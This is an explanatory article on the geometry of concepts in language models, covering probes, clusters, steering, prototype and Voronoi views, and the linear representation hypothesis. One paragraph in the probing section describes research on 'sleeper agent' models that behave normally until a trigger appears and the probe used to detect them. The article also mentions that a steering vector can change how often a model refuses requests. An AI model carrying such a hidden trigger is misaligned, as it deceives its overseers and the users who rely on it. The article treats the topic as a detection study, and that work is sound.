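# How language models represent concepts: points, directions, clusters and regions

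## Activations, concepts and the tests that tell the geometries apart

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and gives every possible next token a probability. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often a few thousand long) and changes that vector layer by layer until it can compute a prediction from it. A vector of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*, and the space it lies in is activation space.

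Researchers have known since Word2Vec (2013), which gave each word one vector, that a vector's position carries meaning. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Researchers do not agree on what kind of object in the space corresponds to a concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) states that the field has no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a *feature* loosely enough to cover all the proposals, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts whether a concept is present and causally affects what the model does with it.

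A concept here means a distinction that people can name, such as "dog", "animal" or "Wednesday". Models may well hold other distinctions that nobody has a word for, which is the main claim of Pierucci and colleagues. But most tests require examples that people have labeled, so the evidence is mostly about named concepts.

### From "The capital of France is" to "Paris"

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". A typical tokenizer splits it into five tokens, and the model predicts the next one from the vector at the last position, "is". That vector starts as an entry in a lookup table, the embedding, and the entry for "is" is the same in every sentence. It then becomes the *residual stream*, the running activation to which each layer adds its output. In a standard layer there are two additions:

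h′ = h + Attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so any information about France must reach "is" through it. Each attention head computes a "query" from the vector at "is" and a "key" from the vector at each position up to and including "is". It rescales the dot products of the query with the keys and converts them into weights that add up to one. The head then computes a "value" vector at each of these positions, takes their weighted sum, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the vector at "is".

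The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix into a wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate and multiplies the result back down. Barez and colleagues describe the division of labour roughly: attention routes information, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts. Neither overwrites the vector. The activation at any layer is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most accounts fold into the neighbouring matrices.)

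After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final activation h with an *unembedding vector* wⱼ, of which there is one for each token j in the vocabulary. With a bias bⱼ, which many models fix at zero, this gives the token's *logit*, and the *softmax* turns all the logits into probabilities:

logitⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ

P(j) = exp(logitⱼ) / Σₖ exp(logitₖ)

Only differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

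Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, traced this prompt through Phi-2, a small 32-layer model. They applied the *logit lens*, which multiplies a middle layer's activation by the unembedding vectors as though it were the final layer's. "Paris" did not rank first until around layer 24 or 25.

### Three places where a concept could be

A claim that "dog is a direction" or "dog is a region" is incomplete without a location in the model. One candidate is the set of unembedding vectors, which are parameters set during training and are the same for every prompt. Most common words have their own unembedding vector, but a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces, such as "photoperiodism", does not. This limits how many concepts these vectors can represent.

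The final activation is different from an unembedding vector, although papers often draw both in one picture. The model has only one unembedding vector for "dog", but it computes a new final activation for every context, so many different activations can make "dog" the most likely next word. The softmax formula gives the exact probability of each word from the dot products of the activation with the unembedding vectors. An activation can have a high dot product with the vector for "dog" without lying close to it, if the activation is long and points in roughly the same direction.

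No such formula applies in the middle layers, because every later layer still has to process the activation. The logit lens assumes that a middle activation already has the format the output layer requires, and there is little reason to rely on that. Another method, Patchscopes, pastes an activation into a second prompt and lets the model continue from it. Ma and Wolfinger found that Patchscopes gave "Paris" on the France prompt from about layer 6, some eighteen layers before the logit lens did. They point out that there is no ground truth for what a middle activation means, so the disagreement is hard to settle. By their account, most geometric analyses have studied the output end of the model, while much of the work on steering concerns the middle, and results from one may not hold in the other.

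The token position also matters. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concepts with many members, uses activations recorded at the token just before the concept word. Its data for "animal" therefore come from a model about to write a word such as "dog". Activations recorded at "dog" itself, when the model has just read the word, may form a different shape.

### The candidate geometries

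The main proposals are easiest to tell apart on the same few words.

- As a point, "dog" is a single position, such as its unembedding vector or the mean of many activations about dogs, and activations near it count as dog-like.
- As a direction, "animal" is an arrow, and an activation is more about animals the further it extends along the arrow, whatever else it contains.
- As an affine subspace, "animal" is a flat sheet of a few dimensions, usually some way from the origin, with room along the sheet for dogs and cats to differ.
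- As a polytope, "animal" is a solid with flat faces whose corners are "dog", "cat" and the other kinds.
- As a curve, "Wednesday" is a spot on a closed loop, with "Tuesday" on one side of it and "Thursday" on the other.
- As a cluster, "dog" is a cloud of activations with its own centre and a few directions in which it spreads.
- As a region, "dog" is a cell with exact flat walls that holds every final activation for which "dog" is the top prediction, and "animal" is a union of such cells (in the version of Ma and Wolfinger, the cells of a power diagram, a weighted kind of nearest-centre map).

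Some of these descriptions are compatible. For example, a cluster has a centre, which is a point, and the line from one cluster's centre to another's gives a direction. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from data that several of the descriptions fit about equally well.

### Probes, clusters and interference

A *linear probe* is a classifier with a flat boundary. "Linear" has other senses in this literature, but here it refers only to the boundary. To test for "animal", a researcher collects activations from texts about animals and texts about other things, labels them, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · h + b is positive for the animal texts and negative for the rest. The probe's accuracy on new activations measures how well a flat boundary can separate the two groups. A probe with hidden layers can separate them better, but it is then hard to tell whether the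 activations already represented the concept or the probe computed it. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that is adequate for the task.

Whether a linear probe can isolate a concept depends on how the activations are arranged. Suppose the seven days lay in order along a straight line and nothing else distinguished them. No flat cut could isolate "Wednesday", because any cut that kept it would also keep all the earlier days or all the later ones. If the days lay on a circle, a flat cut could separate any one of them from the other six. A working probe for "Wednesday" would therefore be evidence against the straight line. It would not distinguish the circle from seven points in no particular order, because a flat cut can usually isolate one of those too.

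Clustering tests measure whether activations form groups with gaps between them. A researcher can check whether activations about dogs lie closer to one another than to activations about other things, or have an algorithm group the activations without labels and then check whether the groups match any concept. If "animal" is only a direction, there doesn't have to be a gap. The projection onto that direction could fall smoothly from "dog" through "teddy bear" to "chair", and a probe would still place a threshold somewhere in the middle.

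A probe can also succeed simply because the clusters lie so far apart that almost any cut will separate them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector was the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". None of these examples contained the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the detector ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the triggered activations differed so much from the others that many directions would have separated them. If so, the result is only weak evidence for a special "danger" direction.

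The remaining test concerns concepts that occur together, as in a sentence about a dog that is due at the vet on Wednesday. Suppose that each concept has a direction u of length one and a strength a, and that the activation is the sum of the two. Reading "dog" by a dot product then gives

u(dog) · h = a(dog) + a(Wednesday) × [u(Wednesday) · u(dog)]

The last term is *interference*, the error that one concept causes in the reading of another. If concepts are directions, interference is zero when the two directions are at right angles and grows as the angle between them shrinks. If concepts are regions, the question is how far "Wednesday" can move an activation before it crosses the boundary of the "dog" region.

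### Reading a concept and using it

All three tests describe where activations lie, and an activation can hold information that no later layer touches. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. One way to check is to erase what the probe found. If w is the probe's direction, the researcher replaces h with

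h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

which sets the component along w to zero, and repeats this with new probes until they find nothing more. Researchers who did this for parts of speech and syntactic dependencies found, as Belinkov reports, that a property could be easy to probe and yet cost the model little when it was gone. The inference does not run smoothly in the other direction either, since a model whose performance survives the erasure may have kept a second copy elsewhere.

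Models also seem to encode properties that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes experiments on synthetic data in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. Models with smaller representations encoded less of this irrelevant information, which fits the idea that models encode it because they have spare capacity.

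A probe may also rely on a feature that is correlated with the concept. In the synthetic-text experiments of *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), a probe for a concept absent from the representation scored about 50%, or chance, when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task. The score rose with the correlation because the probe could use the main-task feature instead. Similarly, a probe for "dog" may detect parks if most of its training texts about dogs are set in parks.

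The usual causal test is *steering*: change the activation during a forward pass and see whether the output changes in the way the hypothesis predicts. In its common form the researcher adds a multiple of a fixed vector,

h → h + αv

where v is often the mean activation over texts with the concept minus the mean over texts without it. Barez and colleagues give refusal as their worked example: adding or removing one such vector can strongly change how often a model declines requests. Appapogu and colleagues use a different formula,

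h → (1 − α)h + αs

where s is a point sampled from the proposed shape. The choice is not neutral between geometries. Adding v assumes that the same push is right wherever h happens to start, which is what one expects of a direction. Moving towards s assumes only that the concept has a location, so the formula works equally for a curve, a cloud or a flat sheet. It also allows a stricter check. Points sampled from the shape for "animal" should make the model write about animals and nothing else, and they should produce a wide range of animals, not just mammals.

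Steering gives better evidence than probing that a model uses a structure, but the evidence is not conclusive. The added vector may shift several features, or produce the expected text through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A vector that works on one task may also fail on another. Success with one direction does not rule out other structures that represent the same concept.

### Why a geometric claim needs a control

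Spaces with thousands of dimensions have properties that are easy to mistake for findings. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, so almost any angle is unremarkable. In 2,500 dimensions, about the width of a small language model, it is 0.02, and roughly 95% of random pairs meet at between 88 and 92 degrees. If the directions for "dog" and "Wednesday" are nearly perpendicular, that is what we would expect from two random directions.

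A probe can also easily separate arbitrary labels. If we label 50 of 100 words "A" at random and the rest "B", a probe in the same 2,500 dimensions has to satisfy 100 equations, w · h = +1 for each A and −1 for each B, with 2,500 unknowns. Unless the vectors line up in some special way, it can do this for every possible labelling. Even with 5,000 words, a flat boundary through the origin can separate half of all labellings. At these sizes, a perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the vectors encode the labelled distinction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the related point that probes can find more spurious correlations in high dimensions.

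Testing on fresh examples removes most of this problem, and shuffled labels show how much remains. In a *control task*, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, the researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. Ma and Wolfinger ran a similar check in Phi-2. They probed animal words against plant words under three definitions of a concept and got error rates between 0.11 and 0.15. When they mixed the two categories at random, the rates rose to between 0.48 and 0.50, about what guessing would give, so the animal–plant distinction is present in Phi-2's representations.

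Claims about angles or shapes should be tested against random vectors, or against random sets of words put through the same procedure, since shuffled labels do not help with such claims. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the published evidence for category polytopes fails this comparison. The corresponding control for steering is to push the activations by the same amount in a random direction.

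## Concepts as points: prototypes, centroids and the space around them

In the oldest proposal, each concept has one vector, and an activation is assigned to the concept whose vector is nearest. Word2Vec has a single vector for each word, so "bank" has the same position in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. In a language model, a concept's vector could be an unembedding vector or a *centroid*, the mean of a set of activations. The centroid is a natural choice because it minimizes the total squared distance to those activations.

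"Nearest" usually refers to Euclidean distance, though people who work with word vectors often compare cosines instead. For vectors of length one, the two methods give the same ranking because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

### Why points imply regions

Take a set of centres c₁, c₂ and so on. An activation h is closer to cᵢ than to cⱼ when ‖h − cᵢ‖² < ‖h − cⱼ‖². Multiplying out both sides gives a term ‖h‖² on each, which cancels and leaves

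2(cᵢ − cⱼ) · h > ‖cᵢ‖² − ‖cⱼ‖²

This condition is linear in h, so the boundary between the two concepts is flat. It bisects the line between the centres at a right angle. The territory of "dog" is the set of activations that satisfy one such inequality for every other centre. The concepts' territories are the cells of a *Voronoi diagram*.

Every cell is convex, because if two activations both satisfy the linear inequalities that define the cell, so does every point on the straight segment between them. Representing concepts as points and assigning each activation to the nearest centre therefore divides the space into convex regions with flat walls. But some divisions of space into convex cells do not come from any set of centres, so evidence that concepts are convex regions does not by itself show that they are points.

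The output layer of a language model picks the token with the highest wⱼ · h + bⱼ, whereas the nearest-centre rule picks the centre with the highest cⱼ · h − ½‖cⱼ‖². Without biases, the two rules agree everywhere only if all the unembedding vectors have the same length. Otherwise each centre needs a weight, as in the power diagram of Ma and Wolfinger.

### Prototypes and Gärdenfors's convexity claim

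The idea of a concept as a central point also has a history in psychology. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, which is hard to explain if a concept is a definition that a thing either meets or fails. Prototype theory, which Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, explains such judgements by similarity to a typical member of the category. Its main rival, exemplar theory, holds that people store individual examples and compare new things with them.

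The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors described prototypes geometrically in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities that people can perceive or understand. *Y&X* (Ji and Xiao, 2026), a paper on the logic of convex shapes, gives the example of colour, with hue, saturation and lightness as dimensions and "blue" as a convex region. *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language* (Gärdenfors, 2024) restates the general claim that a natural concept is a convex region in such a space. "Natural" here means roughly the kind of concept that languages have words for and that children learn without much instruction. "Blue or orange" is not natural in this sense, and its region is not convex, since it has a gap between the two colours.

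One argument for the claim that concepts are convex is the derivation above, in which prototypes and the nearest-centre rule give convex cells. Convexity would also help learning, because someone who has seen two shades of blue could infer that the shades between them are blue too. The case is strongest for simple properties. Strößner, in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, accepts an evolutionary argument by Gerhard Jäger for colour terms, but points out that it does not easily extend to most nouns, such as "apple", which covers a colour, a shape and a taste at once.

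The main objection is that the derivation depends on how distance is measured. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that every argument for convexity rests on controversial assumptions, including that distance is Euclidean and that distances to all prototypes count equally. If the distance to "dog" counts double, the ‖h‖² terms no longer cancel, the boundary becomes a sphere around "dog", and the region outside the sphere is not convex. With city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension, every point in the box with two points at opposite corners lies between them, so a convex region has to be a box. But the region for "child" in a space of age and height is a slanted strip, because older children are taller.

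A prototype theorist can replace convexity with a weaker condition, that the region be star-shaped, meaning that it contains the straight segment from the prototype to each member. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) rebuilds the framework on star-shaped sets with fuzzy edges. Gärdenfors replies to his critics that convexity is an empirical hypothesis, so listing ways it could be false only shows that it has empirical content.

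None of this obviously applies to language models, because the coordinates of an activation have no assigned meaning. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) warns against naively equating neural spaces with cognitive ones, though the two may be closely related. Models trained on text show some sign of a relation. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that the geometry of colour, pitch and emotion is weak in early layers, takes shape in the middle ones and fades towards the output.

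### Measuring convexity in networks

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023), Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues tested the hypothesis on networks for images, audio, human movement, medical images and text. Their text model was RoBERTa, which learns by filling in masked words, and the concepts were the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer and labelled each post with the topic the classifier predicted. Then they measured, layer by layer, how close the activations for each topic came to filling a convex region.

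They used two scores. For the Euclidean score, they took two activations with the same predicted topic, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, and ran each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points for which the model still predicts that topic. The graph score allows for data that may lie on a curved surface. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path through these links between two activations with the same topic, and calculated the share of activations in between that also had that topic.

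Both scores were well above chance in all five domains, and training the whole network on the labels generally raised them. Chance for the graph score is about one divided by the number of classes, or 0.05 for 20 topics. The Euclidean score in the last layer is uninformative because a linear classifier with a softmax has convex regions there whatever the network has learned. The middle layers are more informative. The layers above them could in principle combine activations into regions of any shape, including disconnected ones, but mostly did not.

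The evidence for the learning argument was weaker. Tětková and colleagues correlated each class's convexity before fine-tuning with the share of its examples that the model recognised afterwards. They call the association strong, but the correlations were only 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean one, so convexity accounts for about 5% of the variation in recognition between classes. Newsgroup topics are also much broader than "dog". Finally, convex regions would fit several of the rival geometries equally well.

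### Learning a concept from a few examples

A more direct test of whether concepts act as points is to build a prototype from a few examples and use it to classify new ones. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, did this with ResNet50, an image network trained on 1,000 categories. They took 1,000 new categories, such as "coati" and "numbat", and averaged the activations from a few pictures of each. Then, for pairs of categories, they assigned each test picture to the category with the nearer average. This rule was 98.6% accurate with five pictures per category and 92.0% accurate with one. On raw pixels or in an untrained network, its accuracy was between about 50% and 65%.

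Their theory explains when this works. The activations for one category form a cloud with a centroid and some spread. Let Δ be the distance between the centroids of categories a and b, and let R measure each cloud's spread. Suppose the learner sees one example of each and then a test item from a. On average, the squared distance from the item to a's example is 2Rₐ², because both vary around the same centroid. The squared distance to b's example is Δ² + Rₐ² + R_b². If the learner averages m examples instead of one, the second quantity exceeds the first by

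Δ² + (R_b² − Rₐ²)/m

and the item is on average closer to the right prototype when this is positive. The full formula divides by Rₐ² and compares the result with the random variation around it:

SNR = ½ × [Δ²/Rₐ² + (R_b²/Rₐ² − 1)/m] / √(1/(Dₐm) + O_b/m + Oₐ)

The predicted error rate is the area under a normal curve beyond the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), so an SNR of 1 gives 16% errors and an SNR of 2 gives about 2%. Dₐ is the effective number of dimensions in which cloud a spreads. It equals k if the cloud spreads equally in k directions and not at all in the others. Oₐ and O_b measure how much of each cloud's variation is along the line between the centroids.

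The task is easier when the centroids are far apart relative to the spread. It is also easier when the clouds have more dimensions, because the distance from a test item to a single example varies a lot by chance in few dimensions, and this variation averages out in many. For two equally wide clouds with no overlap terms, a squared distance between centroids of half the squared spread, and one example each, the formula gives an error of about 19% in 12 dimensions and 7% in 35. Sorscher and colleagues estimated roughly these dimensions for recordings from the visual cortex of macaques and for the trained network, respectively.

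When two clouds differ in spread, the prototype rule makes more errors on one concept than on the other. A test item from a very wide cloud can be closer on average to an example from the neighbouring narrow cloud than to one from its own. In one pair of flowers, the network recognised prairie gentians 87% of the time and plumbagos 44%, which is worse than guessing. This bias shrinks as the number of examples grows, but Oₐ does not. Even with perfect centroids, the rule still makes errors that a better linear classifier would avoid by taking the shape of the clouds into account. So the prototype rule is close to the best available with a few examples, but less accurate than such a classifier with many.

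Two networks can also reach the same accuracy with different geometry. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that differences in accuracy between visual areas in human brain scans came from the distance between centroids, while differences across most layers of artificial networks came from dimension.

Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, applied the theory to text, using embeddings from various layers of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They confirmed that it also applies to an embedding model from OpenAI. They report that the geometric properties change from layer to layer in ways unique to language models, so the image results do not reliably show how the representation of "dog" develops through a language model's layers.

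### A dog is an animal, but an animal need not be a dog

Distance, cosine and dot product are all the same from "dog" to "animal" as from "animal" to "dog", so none of them can express the fact that every dog is an animal but most animals are not dogs. The image experiments did produce lopsided errors, but those came from the spread of the clouds, which can't be recovered from their centres.

The nearest-centre rule makes the problem worse, because if "dog" and "animal" are both centres in one Voronoi diagram, their cells do not overlap, and an activation that belongs to "dog" cannot also belong to "animal". One could draw separate diagrams for kinds of animal and for broader categories, but something other than the points would have to connect them. One could also give each concept a radius, so that the ball for "animal" contains the ball for "dog". This works, but it makes each concept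 a region rather than a point. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2024) starts from the question of how a model encodes that a dog is a kind of mammal, and answers it with directions and polytopes instead.

### Context moves the points

The activation for "dog" differs from sentence to sentence, so a single point can at best summarize it. How much the summary leaves out depends on how context changes the activations. If asking about feelings shifted every word's activation by the same vector, we could subtract that vector and recover a fixed set of points.

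Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured these shifts in 23 models from six families. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and none were tuned to follow instructions. For each of about 1,000 words, they recorded the activation at the word w in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: w." They then recorded it again in five prompts that each brought out one aspect of w, such as its category, its sensory properties or a typical situation. A word's displacement is its activation in one of the five prompts minus its activation in the neutral one.

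The displacements differed from word to word, and the single direction that best explained this variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of it. But the displacements were far from random. Their reported spread corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees from the average displacement, whereas unrelated directions in such a space would be close to 90 degrees apart. Context therefore seems to move all words substantially in a shared direction, while also moving each word in its own way. Hu and colleagues emphasize the word-specific part, and describe steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that ignores it.

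Some of the word-specific part is systematic. In the four models for which they give figures, words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words strayed less from the average direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, and the better evidence comes from a transfer test. In it, they predicted how context would move a word in Llama, Ministral or Gemma by averaging the displacements of other words in the same model, weighted by how similarly the words moved in Qwen2.5-7B. This prediction beat both shuffled weights and random vectors, which scored near zero.

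The relative positions of the words were also similar across models. Hu and colleagues conclude that a concept's relations to other concepts are stable, even though its position is not. This supports part of the view of concepts as points, at least for English words in short prompts that mention an aspect of a concept without saying anything new about it. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that these relations can also change when the prompt states different ones. A rule in the prompt determined whether a set of concepts formed a cycle or a branching tree, and the model used that shape, although the shape was clean only in larger models.

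### What to expect if concepts are points

Between two concepts, the nearest-centre rule is a linear probe with w = c(dog) − c(cat) and an offset that puts the boundary halfway between the centres. A successful linear probe is therefore not evidence against the view that concepts are points. That view predicts that the probe's direction depends on which concepts are compared. "Dog" against "cat" gives a different vector from "dog" against "chair", and neither is the single direction for "dog".

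Separating "dog" from everything else is harder for a probe, because the "dog" cell may have many walls and the probe has only one flat boundary. The probe must fail if the centre of "dog" is a weighted average of other centres, because its score for "dog" is then the same average of their scores, and at least one of them scores at least as high. With a few hundred concepts in a few thousand dimensions, such an arrangement would be a coincidence, and one flat boundary will usually be enough.

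Representing concepts as points gives very little reason to expect activations to form clusters. A Voronoi diagram exists for any set of centres, even if the activations fill the space evenly. Gaps appear only if the spread around each centre is small compared with the distance to the next, which is an extra assumption. The simplest cluster model, a centroid with equal spread in all directions, is a baseline in the MAXBENCH benchmark of Appapogu and colleagues. Gaussian cluster models give each cluster its own shape.

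Interference from the context changes which centre is nearest only when it passes a threshold. Suppose an activation starts at the centre of "dog" and the rest of the sentence adds a vector v. The activation stays nearer to "dog" than to "cat" until the part of v that points from "dog" towards "cat" exceeds half the distance between the two centres. In 2,500 dimensions, a random v has only about a fiftieth of its length along that line, so it would typically have to be about 25 times as long as the distance between the centres to change which is nearest. Real contexts are not random, though, and one that regularly pushes "dog" activations towards "cat" will cause errors no matter how accurately we estimate the centres.

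The rule also assigns each activation to exactly one concept, but a sentence about a dog that is due at the vet on Wednesday involves both an animal and a day. To cover every combination of 1,000 animals and seven days, a single diagram would need 7,000 centres, while a model that adds an animal vector to a day vector needs only 1,007 vectors.

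## Concepts as directions: what "linear" means and how far it holds

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that models represent concepts as directions, whose vectors they can add. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear method.

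The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature is a direction. It has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any feature that isn't a direction as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim should specify one feature, one model, one location in that model and one dataset.

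The choice of feature alone can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

### An offset, a readout and an intervention

Even for one concept in one model, "linear" can mean three things. For gender, they are:

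- Offset: w(queen) − w(king), w(woman) − w(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector u.
- Readout: log [P(female) / P(male)] = u · h + b, so a flat boundary separates the two values and the distance from it gives the odds.
- Intervention: replacing h with h + cv raises the odds of female over male as c grows, and leaves the odds of French over English where they were.

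A readout can work even when word pairs have no common offset. Suppose "king" lies at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 5), "man" at (0, 3) and "woman" at (1, −4). The first coordinate separates the male words from the female ones. But the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 5) and the step from "man" to "woman" is (1, −7), which is nearly the opposite direction.

The evidence for offsets began with word analogies, and it depends heavily on which analogies researchers test. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. Its developers reported 75% accuracy on questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", but accuracy fell below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark.

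Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the three claims relate at the output layer. They treat a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same, and specify it with *counterfactual pairs*, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, and "king" and "roi" differ in language. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be in both French and Russian.

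If the offset claim holds, the readout follows from the softmax in one line:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (w(queen) − w(king)) · h = a u · h

The number a is positive and may differ between "king"/"queen" and "roi"/"reine", but the direction u is the same for both. A trained probe could also pick up correlated concepts, such as maleness if most of the French texts were about men, but u(language) comes from word pairs in which gender stays the same.

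The intervention needs a second vector. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which change the odds for gender and for nothing else. If the differences between their activations all point along one vector v, then v must satisfy

v · u(gender) > 0 and v · u(language) = 0

and likewise for every other concept separable from gender. Adding cv to h then raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by c a v · u(gender) and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. So the steering vector for gender has to be perpendicular to the readout vectors of all the other concepts. The readout vector for gender need not be, and the two vectors are parallel only in special cases.

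### One model in two coordinate systems

The difference between the two vectors is easy to miss, because a computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that they are different kinds of object, which becomes visible when one changes the coordinates of activation space. If every activation h becomes Ah for some invertible matrix A, then a steering vector, which is a difference between activations, becomes Av. A probe w has to become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w, because only then does it give the same readings as before:

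(A⁻ᵀw) · (Ah) = w · h

The unembedding vectors follow the same rule as probes, since the model uses them to read the final activation.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to angles. Let A have the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so that it sends an activation (x, y) to (x, y − x). Its inverse transpose sends an unembedding vector (x, y) to (x + y, y). Take the activation h = (2, 1), which becomes (2, −1), and four words:

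| Word | Unembedding vector before | Unembedding vector after | Logit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 |

The logits are the same for this activation and every other one, so the two versions compute the same function. Before the change, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Afterwards they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. The training objective depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it favors neither angle.

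The same example shows how steering with a probe can go wrong. Before the change, (1, 0) is both the probe for gender and the steering vector. Afterwards the probe is still (1, 0), but the steering vector is (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to an activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Adding the probe raises both by 1, so the text becomes more French as well as more female.

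Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn probes into non-zero steering vectors consistently in every coordinate system. The conversion requires first choosing an inner product, which defines right angles and lengths. Researchers often use the ordinary dot product without comment. For example, Yao and colleagues describe work on making models answer truthfully that used the weights of truth probes as one candidate steering vector.

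This problem doesn't affect the offset claim, because parallel vectors stay parallel under any A. It also doesn't affect which vectors span which subspace. But only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and right angles, and rescaling changes distances. How much this matters in a trained model depends on the part of the model being measured. Inside an attention head, one can multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose without changing any output, so cosines between keys are not a property of what the model computes. This is true even with rotary position encoding, which many current models use, although it restricts the choice of matrix. This change to the queries and keys doesn't alter the residual stream, so it is not an objection to measuring angles there.

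### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose the inner product so that causally separable concepts are at right angles. They call any inner product with this property a *causal inner product*. Under it, each concept's readout vector and steering vector coincide, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

Checking every pair of concepts would be impossible, so they find the inner product from the vocabulary. They assume that if one picks a token at random, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any separable concept. Learning that the word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The inner product they use is then

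⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ u′

and the steering vector is v = C⁻¹u. This amounts to *whitening*, which stretches and squeezes the space until the cloud of unembedding vectors has the same spread in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products. The assumption does not fix the formula completely. It leaves *d* free scaling factors, and Park and colleagues set them all to one for simplicity.

In the worked example, the four words after the change of coordinates have a covariance matrix C with rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse, C⁻¹, has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is zero, so the two vectors are again at right angles under this inner product. Multiplying the gender probe (1, 0) by C⁻¹ gives (4, −4), a multiple of the correct steering vector.

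### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, whose unembedding vectors have 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capital cities and four pairs of languages, with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. To test whether a concept's word pairs share a common offset, they left out each pair in turn, computed the concept's direction from the others, and measured how far the left-out pair's offset extended along it. The left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception they name is the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats", which did not seem to have a direction.

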